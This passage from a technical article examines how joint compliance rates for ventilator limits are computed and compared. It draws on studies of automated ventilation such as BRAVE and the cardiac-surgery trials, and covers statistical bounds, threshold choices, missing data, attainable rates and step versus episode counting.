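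Each patient had three hours of conventional ventilation, one hour without recording, and then three hours of automated ventilation. Conventional ventilation always came first, partly because staff who switch back from the automated mode tend to copy its settings. But because the order was fixed, any change in the patients over those seven hours could be mistaken for an effect of the ventilator mode.

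Goossen and colleagues replaced the fixed ranges for etCO2 and SpO2 with bands around a target that a clinician chose for each patient. An optimal breath had to be within 2.5 mmHg of the carbon dioxide target and within 1.5 percentage points of the saturation target. A breath more than 5.5 mmHg or 3 points away was critical. The limits for tidal volume and pressure were almost the same as in the table above.

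The next table gives the share of breaths in the optimal zone. Each figure is the median across the 20 patients, with the lower and upper quartiles in brackets.

| Optimal breaths (%) | Conventional | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| etCO2 | 57.9 (9.3–77.8) | 90.1 (77.7–98.8) |
| SpO2 | 44.5 (4.0–79.8) | 93.4 (57.4–97.2) |
| Tidal volume | 62.3 (32.0–93.3) | 55.8 (11.2–92.6) |
| Maximum pressure | 100 (100–100) | 99.9 (98.4–100) |
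| All four together | 2.7 (0–23.4) | 30.5 (0.9–66.3) |

Under conventional ventilation, each of the four measurements was in range for a median of at least 44% of breaths, but all four were in range together for a median of under 3%. Automation raised the joint median about elevenfold but slightly lowered two of the four single medians.

Tidal volume is one of those two. The study's abstract lists it among the measurements that improved, but the results show a fall from 62.3% to 55.8%. The median was 7.7 ml/kg in the conventional period and 7.9 in the automated one, both just under the limit of 8, where a small shift moves many breaths over the limit. Goossen and colleagues suggest that the accuracy of the height entered into the ventilator may also matter. The mode works from height, so an error could put a long run of breaths on the wrong side of the limit.

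The improvement in SpO2 also calls for some caution. Clinicians set the targets again at the start of each three-hour period, so the same patient could have different limits in the two modes. Median SpO2 was 99% in both, but the median share of breaths close to the target more than doubled. The readings may have varied less under automation, or clinicians may have chosen targets nearer to 99% the second time. Either change can raise a joint rate, but only the first would be due to the ventilator.

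### Why the medians break the bounds

For $k$ limits, the lower bound on the joint rate is the sum of the single-limit rates minus $k-1$. The automated medians in BRAVE give a bound of 90.1 + 93.4 + 55.8 + 99.9 − 300 = 39.2%, but the joint median was 30.5%, nearly nine points below this supposed minimum.

The critical zone has the same problem in the other direction. By Boole's inequality, the joint critical share should not exceed the sum of the four single shares. Under conventional ventilation, the single medians were 2.3% for etCO2, 0.6% for tidal volume and 0% for both SpO2 and pressure, which add up to 2.9%, but the joint median was 16.6%. Every breath in the analysis belongs to exactly one zone, so the shares of optimal, acceptable and critical breaths should sum to 100%, but their medians sum to 77.4% in the conventional period and 77.7% in the automated one.

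These mismatches don't point to a mistake in the data. The bounds hold within each patient, and they survive averaging, because the mean of a sum equals the sum of the means. With a bar for the mean over patients,

$$\bar J\ge\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bar p_j-(k-1)$$

The lower bound does not hold for medians. For example, suppose one patient misses the oxygen limit in every breath, a second misses the carbon dioxide limit in every breath, and a third misses the pressure limit in every breath, while each always keeps the other two limits. For each limit, the three patients' shares are 0%, 100% and 100%, so the median is 100%. But no patient ever keeps all three limits at once, so the joint median is 0%. The bound does hold for the means, since each limit's mean is 66.7%, which gives a lower bound of 0%, and the joint mean is 0%.

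The quartiles in BRAVE are consistent with a milder version of this. Under automation, at least a quarter of patients had an optimal tidal volume in no more than 11.2% of their breaths, and at least a quarter had an optimal SpO2 in no more than 57.4%. If few patients were in both groups, close to half of all patients had a low joint share because of one measurement or the other, even though the median for SpO2 stayed above 90%.

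The upper end of the range does hold for medians. A patient's joint share can never exceed that patient's share for any one limit, so the joint median can't exceed the lowest single median. In the automated period of BRAVE, the lowest was 55.8%, for tidal volume. The joint median would have equaled that if the other three measurements had been in range in every breath, so misses on those three lowered it by about 25 points, even though each had a median of at least 90%.

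*Effects of Automated Versus Conventional Ventilation on Quality of Oxygenation* (Botta, van Meenen and colleagues, 2024) reports means as well as medians, so readers can check both. The study analysed 53 critically ill patients from a trial in the Netherlands and Switzerland. Each patient spent about three hours in each mode, in random order. The researchers scored only oxygenation, with one zone for SpO2 and another for the combination of PEEP and FiO2, which they compared with a standard table of suitable pairs. They combined the two into an overall zone for each breath.

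| Optimal breaths (%) | Automated, mean | Conventional, mean | Automated, median | Conventional, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpO2 | 91.7 | 84.7 | 98.0 | 99.8 |
| PEEP and FiO2 | 48.6 | 51.1 | 34.2 | 54.4 |
| Lower bound from the two rows above | 40.3 | 35.8 | 32.2 | 54.2 |
| Joint share reported | 45.9 | 45.9 | 19.4 | 25.3 |

Both joint means are within their ranges, but both joint medians are below their supposed minimum. For conventional ventilation, the median is less than half that minimum.

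Means, unlike medians, also allow the joint rates to be compared with what independence would give. If meeting the two limits were independent, the joint means would be 44.6% and 43.3%. By Erdely's measure, the actual figures are about a third of the way from independence to the upper bound in both modes, so breaths with a good SpO2 were somewhat more likely to have suitable settings too. Automation's mean was seven points higher for SpO2 and 2.5 points lower for the settings, and the joint means were equal. Neither single difference was statistically significant, but a reader who saw only the SpO2 row would have expected automation to do better overall.

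A statistical test found no difference in joint rates between automated and conventional ventilation (P = 0.963). The median was 19.4% under automation (quartiles 0.1% and 99.9%) and 25.3% under conventional ventilation (quartiles 0% and 100%). In each mode, at least a quarter of patients had almost no optimal breaths, and at least another quarter had almost only optimal breaths. The six-point gap between the medians means little because the median depends on the few patients in between.

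### The same difference analysed by breath and by time

In BRAVE, the rise in optimal ventilation was statistically significant when Goossen and colleagues compared the modes by breath (P < 0.001), but not when they used breath durations to compare the share of time spent in the optimal zone (P = 0.09). The median rose from 2.7% to 30.5% in both analyses.

The breath analysis used a different statistical model, a mixed-effects logistic regression, in which every breath is an observation and each patient has a separate baseline. At 15 breaths a minute, one patient supplies about 2,700 breaths in three hours. Neighbouring breaths are four seconds apart and nearly always resemble each other, so they add far less information than as many independent breaths would. The model also estimated a single effect of the ventilator mode for all patients. The estimate was 1.79 on the log-odds scale (95%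 confidence interval 1.75 to 1.83), which corresponds to about six times the odds of an optimal breath.

The time analysis used beta regression, a method for outcomes that are proportions, with each patient's percentage of time as the outcome. Its estimate was 0.65, with an interval from −0.11 to 1.41. That interval is 19 times as wide, and it includes zero, which would mean no effect. It is a more believable reflection of what 20 patients can establish, although it may be too wide. Goossen and colleagues mention no term for the patient in this model, and ignoring that each person appears in both modes usually widens the interval.

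The drop in critical ventilation is more robust, with a P value below 0.001 by breath and 0.01 by time. Ventilation in the acceptable zone fell clearly by breath (P below 0.001) but rose slightly by time, and that rise could easily be chance (P = 0.86).

### Trials after cardiac surgery

A larger trial, *Fully automated postoperative ventilation in cardiac surgery patients* (De Bie, Neto and colleagues, 2020), avoided the problem of a fixed order by randomising 220 patients at the end of their operations, 109 to automated and 111 to conventional ventilation. It scored the first three hours afterwards. Patients on automated ventilation spent on average 29.7 percentage points more of their time in the optimal zone (95% CI 22.1 to 37.4) and 2.5 points less in the critical zone (95% CI 1 to 4).

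These are differences between means, so they can be added. If optimal time rose by 29.7 points and critical time fell by 2.5, acceptable time must have fallen by 27.2. Most of the benefit came from turning acceptable ventilation into optimal ventilation, and rather little from removing dangerous ventilation, so it is unclear how much the patients gained. Severe hypoxaemia (SpO2 below 85%) was nevertheless about a quarter as likely with automation.

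Nijbroek and colleagues report that 69% of breaths under automation in that trial were optimal, far above BRAVE's 30.5%, even allowing for the difference between a mean and a median. The two trials had different patients and different limits. The optimal etCO2 range was 16 mmHg wide in Nijbroek and colleagues' cardiac scheme and 5 mmHg wide in BRAVE. Goossen and colleagues describe the optimal ranges as similar in width and attribute the gap partly to their narrower acceptable range, but narrowing that range can only move breaths from acceptable to critical, which doesn't reduce the optimal share. Tidal volume is a more likely cause, since it was optimal more often under automation in the cardiac trial and less often in BRAVE.

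The trial by Nijbroek and colleagues shows that the sensor can matter too. All 78 patients in the analysis had automated ventilation after cardiac surgery, and only the method of measuring carbon dioxide differed. A mainstream sensor sits in the breathing circuit, while a sidestream device draws a gas sample through a thin tube, which delays the reading. The mean share of optimal breaths was 79% with mainstream sensors and 69% with sidestream ones. The researchers aimed to show that sidestream measurement was at most 20% worse, but could not, because the ratio of the two means was 0.87 with a lower confidence limit of 0.77, below the required 0.80.

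The same sensor supplied the readings used to steer the ventilator and to assign each breath to a zone. Mainstream readings were higher throughout, so some of the ten-point gap could come from the scoring rather than the care. A hospital that changes its sensors could see a different joint rate even if it ventilates patients the same way.

The medians and means in this trial also rank the two sensor types differently. The median share of time rated optimal was 86% with sidestream sensors and 85% with mainstream ones, while the means were 70% and 79%. Most sidestream patients did well, but a minority did badly enough to pull down the mean, and the median doesn't reflect how badly they did.

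### Breaths with missing measurements

A joint score requires every measurement, so one loose sensor can leave a breath without a zone. In BRAVE, Goossen and colleagues excluded breaths missing any of the four measurements. Most of the gaps came at the end of the automated period, when patients left for brain scans or other procedures. The joint rate for the automated mode is therefore less informative about the end of that period.

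When a breath was missing any of the four measurements, Nijbroek and colleagues counted it as critical if an available measurement was critical, and otherwise assigned it no zone. This follows from the definitions, because one critical value makes a breath critical whatever the missing readings would have been, whereas a breath can't be classed as optimal without all four. But it means that incomplete breaths can be counted only as failures.

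Suppose a patient takes 1,000 breaths, of which 900 have all four measurements. Of these, 630 are optimal, 252 are acceptable and 18 are critical. The other 100 breaths have no etCO2 reading, and ten of them have a critical value on another measurement.

| Rule | Breaths counted | Optimal (%) | Critical (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop every incomplete breath | 900 | 70.0 | 2.0 |
| Keep incomplete breaths only if critical | 910 | 69.2 | 3.1 |
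| Count all breaths and give the possible range | 1,000 | 63.0 to 72.0 | 2.8 to 11.8 |

Between the first two rules, the optimal share barely changes, but the critical share rises by half. In the last row, the 90 undecided breaths are left unclassified. The range for critical breaths is wide there because any of those 90 could have had a critical etCO2. Nijbroek and colleagues report that little of their data was missing, so the effect in their trial was probably small. It would be larger in a ward where sensors often fail, and larger still if they fail mostly when a patient is doing badly.

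Missing data can also exclude whole patients from an analysis. Botta and colleagues made no assumptions about missing values and excluded patients whose breath-by-breath recordings were missing or incomplete, which left 53 of the 96 people in the parent trial. (They give the number of exclusions as 46, which would leave 50.) According to The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a review of a 1,201-patient trial of the same ventilator mode, only 13% of patients had enough data to compare zones.

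In *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II*, Bernardi, Bettex and colleagues (2024) set out their outcomes and analysis before recruiting anyone. The trial is planned for 328 cardiac surgery patients in several countries. Its primary outcome is the share of time in each zone, and the share of breaths is a secondary outcome. The main analysis leaves out patients whose outcome is missing. If any primary outcome data are missing, a second analysis will use multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with plausible values and combines the results. Patients who need the ventilator for less than two hours count as dropouts for the zone comparison, so the joint rate will describe only patients ventilated for at least two hours.

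## Which limits to count, and whether a patient can meet them all

The joint compliance rate depends on the chosen limits as well as the policy. Moving one threshold can turn many successes into failures, and for some patients no ventilator setting meets every limit. The best rate a policy could reach may therefore be well below 100%.

### Limits on settings and limits on the body's response

In pressure-controlled ventilation, a program can enforce the PIP limit before it acts by adding PEEP and the inspiratory pressure and rejecting any pair of settings that totals more than 35 cmH2O. It can't check PaO2 and PaCO2 this way because they depend on the patient's response.

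The same variable can be a setting for one patient and a response for another. *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (Roggeveen and colleagues, 2024) points out that, for most ventilator variables, the ventilation mode determines whether staff control them, the patient controls them or staff only monitor them. Staff always control PEEP and FiO2. IntelliLung, the learned policy that Yousuf and colleagues are developing, covers both volume-controlled and pressure-controlled ventilation, so it sets the tidal volume for some patients and only observes it for others.

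Limiting driving pressure and PEEP separately does not keep their sum, the PIP, within its own limit. IntelliLung may choose a driving pressure of up to 26 cmH2O and a PEEP of up to 20 cmH2O, which together give a PIP of 46 cmH2O. In the version with discrete settings, Yousuf and colleagues also keep only the combinations that occur in the training records, 1,870 of 26,880. They reason that clinicians avoid dangerous combinations, such as a very small tidal volume with very little oxygen. But the filter is the same for every patient, so a combination that suited one patient remains available for another it would harm. Yousuf and colleagues acknowledge that the policy may still propose unsafe actions if the records contain them.

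A cap on PIP brings the single-limit rate for pressure to 100%, but it raises the joint rate only if some patients can also meet the blood-gas limits at the lower pressure. For the other patients, the cap replaces a pressure failure with an oxygen or carbon dioxide failure, which doesn't change the joint rate.

If the list contains only limits on how hard the ventilator works, a policy can score 100% by ventilating too little. Lee, Mahendra and Aswani (2025), in *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation*, penalise a tidal volume of 10 ml/kg or more and an FiO2 of 60% or more, and reward increases in SpO2 when it is below 95%. They reject a policy that never uses aggressive settings, because the sickest patients may need them. Such a policy would stay within both limits on settings for every patient, including those it left short of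 oxygen. A useful list therefore includes limits that too little ventilation would break as well as limits that too much would break.

### How thresholds decide the verdict

Yousuf and colleagues worked with physicians to choose safe ranges for seven measurements, which they use in IntelliLung's reward.

| Measurement | Safe range |
|---|---|
| PaO2 (mmHg) | 55 to 80 |
| Oxygen saturation in a blood sample (%) | 88 to 96 |
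| Oxygen saturation from a skin sensor (%) | 88 to 96 |
| PaCO2 (mmHg) | 28 to 55 |
| Blood pH | 7.3 to 7.45 |
| Mean arterial pressure (mmHg) | 60 to 109 |
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 70 to 109 |

A patient with a PaO2 of 57 mmHg meets IntelliLung's oxygen limit, and a patient with a PaO2 of 95 mmHg does not. Yu and colleagues used a floor of 60 mmHg, which the second patient meets and the first does not.

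Clinical recommendations differ too, partly because they concern different patients. For ventilated patients with sepsis, the German *S3 guideline on sepsis*, updated in 2025, suggests a PaO2 of 70 to 90 mmHg or a saturation of 92% to 96%. It grades this as a weak recommendation based on very low-quality evidence about mortality. *Brain Protective Ventilation Strategies in Severe Acute Brain Injury* recommends a PaO2 of 80 to 120 mmHg, which overlaps with IntelliLung's range only at 80 mmHg. For acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), the open textbook chapter *9.9 Ventilation in Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome*, from eCampusOntario, advises keeping PaO2 above 55 mmHg.

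| Rule for PaO2 (mmHg) | 57 | 65 | 85 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelliLung, 55 to 80 | met | met | missed | missed |
| Test in the digital twins, 60 or more | missed | met | met | met |
| Sepsis, 70 to 90 | missed | missed | met | missed |
| Acute brain injury, 80 to 120 | missed | missed | met | met |
| ARDS, above 55 | met | met | met | met |

Large trials have not shown that one of these ranges saves more lives. *Conservative Oxygen Targets in Mechanically Ventilated Patients (OXY-BREATHES)* pooled nine randomised trials with 20,447 patients. Mortality was similar under conservative targets (a saturation of 88% to 94%, or a PaO2 below 80) and liberal ones (a saturation of at least 94%, or a PaO2 of at least 90). The UK-ROX trial, with 16,500 patients, found no meaningful reduction in deaths when staff aimed for a saturation of 90%, according to Currents' *Conservative Oxygen Therapy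 in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adult Patients* (2025). *Association between oxygen saturation ranges and mortality*, an observational study of patients with ARDS caused by sepsis, found the lowest mortality between 93% and 99%. This evidence is weaker because the sickest patients are the hardest to keep above 93%. Since the trials do not clearly favour one range, it is worth checking whether a policy still ranks first when the oxygen thresholds move within these disputed limits.

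A ceiling can also change which patients fail. With a floor alone, the sickest patients fail most often, but adding a ceiling can make the healthier ones fail more. *Epidemiology, Ventilatory Patterns, and Outcomes in Acute Hypoxemic Respiratory Failure* (von Düring, Goligher and colleagues, 2026) describes 8,280 invasively ventilated patients in nine Toronto intensive care units. The median saturation was 97%, so at least half of the patients with a reading would have exceeded IntelliLung's ceiling of 96%. The median was also 97% in the mild group, so at least half of that group would have exceeded it. Among patients with severe respiratory failure, the middle half had saturations from 90% to 96%, so at least half would have met the limit.

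Some of IntelliLung's ranges also overlap. Three of the seven concern oxygen, and two concern carbon dioxide and acidity, which the Henderson–Hasselbalch equation connects:

$$\text{pH}=6.1+\log_{10}\frac{[\text{HCO}_3^-]}{0.03\times\text{PaCO}_2}$$

The numerator is the blood bicarbonate concentration, normally about 24 mmol/L. At that level, keeping pH between 7.3 and 7.45 requires a PaCO2 between about 36 and 50 mmHg. A patient with a PaCO2 of 54 would meet the carbon dioxide limit but miss the pH limit. For patients with normal bicarbonate, the pH range is stricter at both ends than the listed PaCO2 range of 28 to 55, so the PaCO2 range has no effect on the joint rate.

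### High carbon dioxide by choice

Ventilating with low volumes and pressures protects the lung but removes less carbon dioxide. According to the eCampusOntario chapter, clinicians sometimes accept a higher PaCO2 for this reason, a practice called permissive hypercapnia. A fixed ceiling on PaCO2 counts this decision as a failure, so the rate at which clinicians stay within limits would not distinguish deliberate choices from lapses in care.

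A floor on pH can help because pH reflects whether the body has adapted to high carbon dioxide. Suppose two patients both have a PaCO2 of 65 mmHg. The first has had high carbon dioxide for a long time, and the kidneys have raised bicarbonate to 35 mmol/L, so the equation gives a pH of 7.35. The second still has a bicarbonate of 24 mmol/L, which gives a pH of 7.19. Both patients exceed a PaCO2 ceiling of 60 mmHg, but only the second falls below a pH floor of 7.3.

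For other patients, even a moderately high PaCO2 is a problem. *The neurological phoenix*, a review of care after cardiac arrest, gives the 2025 guideline target as 35 to 45 mmHg. The reasons are the same as for the brain-injured patients in the BRAVE study. A PaCO2 of 52 mmHg would be too high for these patients but within both IntelliLung's range and the limit of 60.

One way to handle these differences is to give each patient a personal range, as BRAVE did for carbon dioxide and oxygen saturation, and set $m_{ij}=1$ when the patient is inside it. The joint rate then measures how often patients met their own targets. Meuwese, Melkert and Jonkman (2026) make a similar case for pressure and volume limits, since the risk of lung injury depends on how stiff the lung is, how much of it can reopen, and how the settings interact. The ranges need to be recorded before the policy acts. Otherwise,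 someone could turn a miss into a success by raising a patient's carbon dioxide limit after seeing a high result.

### Why longer lists give lower rates

Adding a limit multiplies each patient's product by another 0 or 1. A patient who failed under the old list still fails, and one who passed may now fail, so the joint rate can only fall or stay the same. Tightening a threshold has the same effect.

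The plan for a Chinese trial called REALVENT shows how easily figures from different lists end up side by side. Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time algorithm-driven ventilation feedback*, plan to test in 208 patients with ARDS whether automated alerts help clinicians ventilate more gently. Their main outcome is the share of hours in which all four of these limits hold:

- tidal volume below 8 ml/kg
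- driving pressure below 15 cmH2O
- plateau pressure below 30 cmH2O
- mechanical power below 17 joules per minute

Mechanical power is the energy the ventilator delivers to the lungs and airways each minute, so it rises with breathing rate as well as volume and pressure. To set their sample size, Su and colleagues assumed the joint rate would rise from 47% to 67%. The 47% comes from unpublished observations at one hospital and covers only the first three limits.

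The fourth limit could lower the rate a lot. In von Düring and colleagues' Toronto patients, the median mechanical power was 20 joules per minute, so fewer than half of those with a reading were below 17. Comparing the trial's two groups will still be fair, because both have the same four limits. But 47% is probably too high a forecast for the control group, and 67% may be difficult to reach.

Readers can convert a rate from one list to the other if they know how often mechanical power was the only limit missed. Adding that share of hours to the four-limit rate gives the three-limit rate. Su and colleagues plan to report common failure patterns, including isolated misses on power, so this conversion may be possible. None of their four limits concerns blood gases, so an hour with dangerously low oxygen could count as fully protective. The trial instead monitors severe low oxygen and high carbon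 dioxide as safety outcomes.

### A patient who can't meet every limit

The following idealised calculation assumes a patient whose lungs expand by only 15 mL for each cmH2O of pressure. Each breath includes 250 mL of dead space, which is gas that takes no part in gas exchange. The patient takes 30 breaths a minute and produces 250 mL of carbon dioxide a minute, and PIP must not exceed 35 cmH2O.

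At a PEEP of 10, the highest permitted driving pressure is 35 − 10 = 25 cmH2O. That gives a tidal volume of 15 × 25 = 375 mL, of which 375 − 250 = 125 mL takes part in gas exchange. Over 30 breaths, this effective ventilation is 3.75 litres a minute. PaCO2 then follows from the standard equation

$$\text{PaCO}_2=\frac{0.863\times\text{CO}_2\text{ output}}{\text{effective ventilation}}=\frac{0.863\times250}{3.75}\approx58$$

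where 0.863 converts the units. The patient is just inside the limit of 60 mmHg. But suppose that the patient needs a PEEP of 15 to keep PaO2 above 60, even with a high FiO2.

| PEEP (cmH2O) | Highest driving pressure (cmH2O) | Tidal volume (mL) | Effective volume per breath (mL) | PaCO2 (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 375 | 125 | 58 |
| 12 | 23 | 345 | 95 | 76 |
| 15 | 20 | 300 | 50 | 144 |

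Raising PEEP from 10 to 15 reduces the tidal volume by a fifth, but the dead space stays the same, so the effective volume falls by three fifths. PaCO2 rises to about 144 mmHg, far beyond what permissive hypercapnia normally allows. The patient therefore misses the oxygen limit at a PEEP of 10 and the carbon dioxide limit at 15. A PEEP in between doesn't help, because PaCO2 exceeds 60 mmHg once PEEP is above about 10.3.

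Faster breathing might make up for smaller breaths. In *Computational simulation indicates that moderately high-frequency ventilation can allow safe reduction*, Wang, Das and colleagues (2015) tested three ways of combining smaller breaths with a higher rate in simulated ARDS patients while trying to hold PaCO2 steady. The idealised patient would need about 72 breaths a minute at a PEEP of 15. IntelliLung allows at most 60, which would still leave PaCO2 at about 72 mmHg. This calculation ignores the fact that very fast breathing also gives the lungs less time to fill and empty.

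The calculation also assumes that PEEP does not change lung stiffness or dead space. If a PEEP of 15 reopened enough lung to raise the expansion from 15 to 18.5 mL per cmH2O, the patient could meet all three limits. But as Roggeveen and colleagues note, too much PEEP can make the lung stiffer and increase dead space, which would worsen the conflict.

Few patients have lungs this stiff. For a predicted body weight of 65 kg, the median stiffness that von Düring and colleagues report corresponds to about 38 mL per cmH2O. In their severe group, only the stiffest quarter fall below about 28. A patient with 28 mL per cmH2O and the same dead space would have no trouble clearing carbon dioxide at a PEEP of 15.

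Adding REALVENT's limit on driving pressure would make it harder for the idealised patient to meet all the limits. A driving pressure below 15 cmH2O gives a tidal volume below 225 mL, which is less than the dead space. In this simple model no fresh gas would reach the working part of the lung, whatever the PEEP.

### The attainable rate

The attainable rate is the highest joint compliance rate that any available choice of treatment could reach in the same patients. Let $A$ be the set of available settings, and let $m_{ij}(a)=1$ if patient $i$ meets limit $j$ under setting $a$. Then

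$$J^{*}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{a\in A}\;\prod_{j=1}^{k}m_{ij}(a)$$

A patient adds to the total only if a single setting meets every limit. The idealised patient can meet the oxygen limit at a PEEP of 15 and the carbon dioxide limit at a PEEP of 10, but adds nothing because no single setting meets every limit.

A researcher could use a simulator to find the attainable rate, since it is not possible to try thousands of ventilator settings on a real patient. For each setting, the researcher would start a simulated patient from its initial state, apply the setting until the blood gases settled, and record which limits held. The patient counts as attainable if at least one setting meets all the limits. *Can computer simulators accurately represent the pathophysiology of individual COPD patients?*, a 2014 paper on patients with chronic obstructive lung disease, describes a closely related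 search that varies tidal volume, breathing rate, the I:E ratio, PEEP and FiO2 within fixed bounds to find settings that reduce the risk of lung injury while maintaining gas exchange.

Testing all 13,440 combinations of settings on each of the 98 twins in the study by Yu and colleagues would take about 1.3 million simulations. At one second each, a hundred processors would finish in less than four hours. Discarding every combination that breaks the pressure limit first would reduce the work further. Trying every sequence of settings over several days would be impossible, because the number of sequences multiplies at each step. Testing constant settings gives a minimum for the attainable rate, since a changing sequence might succeed where no constant setting does.

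Yu and colleagues don't report how many of the 98 twins could meet all three limits, so their 47.96% success rate is hard to judge. If 49 could, T-CQL's 47 successes would be nearly the best possible result. If 93 could, the policy would have succeeded in only about half of them.

Assuming that the percentages count twins, the existing results could help narrow down how many twins can be kept within all the limits, without any new simulation. T-CQL succeeded in 47 twins and the clinicians' policy in 43. If those 43 are all among the 47, at least 47 twins can be kept within the limits. If the two groups don't overlap, at least 90 can. A list of the twins in which each policy succeeded would give the exact minimum.

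Yu and colleagues' simulator adds random noise to each step, so a setting that usually fails may succeed once by luck. Searching 13,440 settings creates many opportunities for such false successes. Rerunning each apparently successful setting with fresh noise would remove most of them.

The result also depends on which treatments count as available. The 2014 search limited PEEP to between 0 and 5 cmH2O, which would rule out the settings that many ARDS patients need. A patient whom no ventilator setting can bring within the limits might still meet them with the help of other treatments. In the severe group in Toronto, 13% of patients were turned onto their fronts and 12% received extracorporeal life support, in which a machine outside the body takes over some of the work of the heart or lungs.

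Even a perfect learned policy may fall short of the attainable rate, because the search tests each patient's response in advance, whereas a policy is based only on the recorded state. If two patients have identical records but one needs a PEEP of 10 and the other a PEEP of 14, a policy that gives both the same setting will not keep both within all the limits.

### What to compare a policy's rate with

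Comparing the share of patients within all limits before and after treatment can help show whether the policy improved anything, but the share stays the same if equal numbers of patients move into and out of range. In hospital records, patients also recover or deteriorate for reasons unrelated to the ventilator. A simulator allows a fairer comparison because a researcher can rerun each patient with the starting settings left unchanged.

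Comparing the policy with clinicians' usual practice shows whether it does better than current care, provided that both sets of figures use the same definitions. Published figures on lung-protective ventilation, which keeps volumes and pressures low, are mostly separate rates for each limit. The table compares the Toronto patients with two other groups. *Time-varying intensity of ventilatory inefficiency and mortality* covers 2,851 patients with ARDS, and *Recorded body height and sex differences in lung-protective ventilation* (Huehn, Willemsen and colleagues, 2026) covers 798 in Aachen.

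| Patients | What the percentage counts | Tidal volume 8 ml/kg or less | Plateau pressure 30 cmH2O or less | Driving pressure limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto, volume-controlled | Patients, on the first day | not given | 97% | 78% (14 or less) |
| 2,851 with ARDS | Patients, on the first day for pressures | 79.0% | 80.2% | 49.6% (15 or less) |
| Aachen, women | Median share of each patient's readings | 55.3% | 100% | 45.7% (below 15) |
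| Aachen, men | Median share of each patient's readings | 76.1% | 100% | 65.1% (below 15) |

The high Toronto figures describe only the 38% of volume-controlled patients whose plateau and driving pressures were recorded, and the others may have been different. For the patients with recorded pressures, the Fréchet bounds put the rate of meeting both pressure limits between 75% and 78%. For the 2,851 patients with ARDS, the same bounds put the rate of meeting all three limits between about 9% and 50%, ignoring missing data. The Aachen figures are medians, so the lower bound doesn't apply to them.

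Measured adherence can depend heavily on how the tidal-volume limit is defined. *Acute lung injury*, a 2026 review, reports only 20% to 39% adherence to the stricter target of 6 ml/kg. Measured adherence also depends on the patient's recorded height, which determines predicted body weight. A breath of 450 mL is 7.9 ml/kg for a woman recorded as 165 cm tall, but 8.6 ml/kg if she is really 160 cm. In the Aachen records, 48% of heights were self-reported. Women there met the tidal-volume limit less often than men, and Huehn and colleagues found that recorded height, rather than sex, was associated with the difference when their model included both.

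Figures for how often clinicians meet all limits at once are scarcer. One is the 47% from REALVENT's planning data. Another comes from a study cited by Yu and colleagues, in which about 37% to 42% of patients received lung-protective ventilation. These percentages are similar to the 43.88% for the clinicians' policy in the digital twins, but they can't confirm it. REALVENT's three limits include no blood-gas target, while the limits in the twins include two blood-gas targets and leave out tidal volume and driving pressure.

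Clinicians' results also show the minimum that is attainable, since any set of limits they met together can be met. At least three quarters of the severe Toronto patients with readings had a PaCO2 of 56 mmHg or less, and at least three quarters had a PIP of 34 cmH2O or less. If the same patients supplied both readings, at least half met both of the corresponding limits from the test in the twins. Finding how many more could have met them, and how many could also have had enough oxygen, would require searching the settings for each patient.

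## Counting moments, episodes or patients, and how precise the count is

Two researchers who agree on the limits can still report very different joint compliance rates for the same patients if one counts moments and the other counts whole episodes. The precision of either rate depends mainly on the number of patients.

### Three rates from the same patients

Suppose a researcher checks $n$ patients at regular time steps. Write $c_{it}=1$ if patient $i$ meets every limit at step $t$ and $c_{it}=0$ otherwise, and let $T_i$ be the number of steps for that patient. Three different rates follow:

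- The step rate is the share of all time steps at which every limit holds, $\sum_i\sum_t c_{it}\,/\,\sum_i T_i$.
- The violation-free rate is the share of episodes in which every limit holds at every step, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\prod_t c_{it}$.
- The fixed-time rate is the share of patients who meet every limit at one chosen step $t^*$, such as 24 hours after the start, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_{it^*}$.

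Under one hypothetical policy, every patient starts outside a limit, comes into range after 24 hours and stays there until the episode ends at 72 hours. The violation-free rate is 0%, the step rate is 67% and the fixed-time rate at 72 hours is 100%.

The choice matters in practice too. Siddiqui, DeRemer and colleagues (2018), in *Variability in the Calculation of Time in Therapeutic Range*, studied 612 patients taking warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting and must be dosed to keep one blood measurement within a range. At the last test before a chosen date, 66.0% of patients were in range. The average patient was in range at 56.5% of tests. When the researchers estimated the values between tests, the average patient was in range 55.1% of the time. These results differ by up to 11 percentage points for the same patients and blood tests.

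### From time steps to whole episodes

With a step rate of 99%, many episodes can still contain a violation, because 72 hours of ventilation contain 36 two-hour steps. Boole's inequality applies to steps just as it does to limits. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses it to show that the probability of an episode containing any unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. Here that number is 36 × 0.01 = 0.36, so at least 64% of episodes are free of violations. The highest possible figure is 99%. If the steps were independent, it would be $0.99^{36}$, or about 70%.

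Where the rate falls in that range depends on how long violations last. Let $L$ be the average number of violating steps in the episodes that have at least one. For episodes of $T$ steps with step rate $s$,

$$\text{violation-free rate}=1-\frac{T(1-s)}{L}$$

Among 100 patients, a 99% step rate means 36 violating steps in total. These could come from 36 patients with one two-hour breach each ($L=1$), or from a single patient outside the limits for all three days ($L=36$). If breaches last 12 hours on average and no patient has more than one, $L$ is 6 and 94% of episodes are free of violations. A stiff lung is usually still stiff two hours later, so assuming that steps are independent is probably too pessimistic for many violations.

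*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) describes how control engineers divide an allowed miss rate among steps, just as they divide it among limits. To guarantee that 90% of 36-step episodes are free of violations, the policy may fail at no more than 0.28% of steps.

These figures depend on the length of a step, so a step rate is hard to interpret without it. In the next table, the step rate stays at 99% and the episode length at 72 hours.

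| Step length | Steps in 72 hours | Lowest violation-free rate | If steps are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 72 | 28% | 48% |
| 2 hours | 36 | 64% | 70% |
| 4 hours | 18 | 82% | 83% |
| 8 hours | 9 | 91% | 91% |

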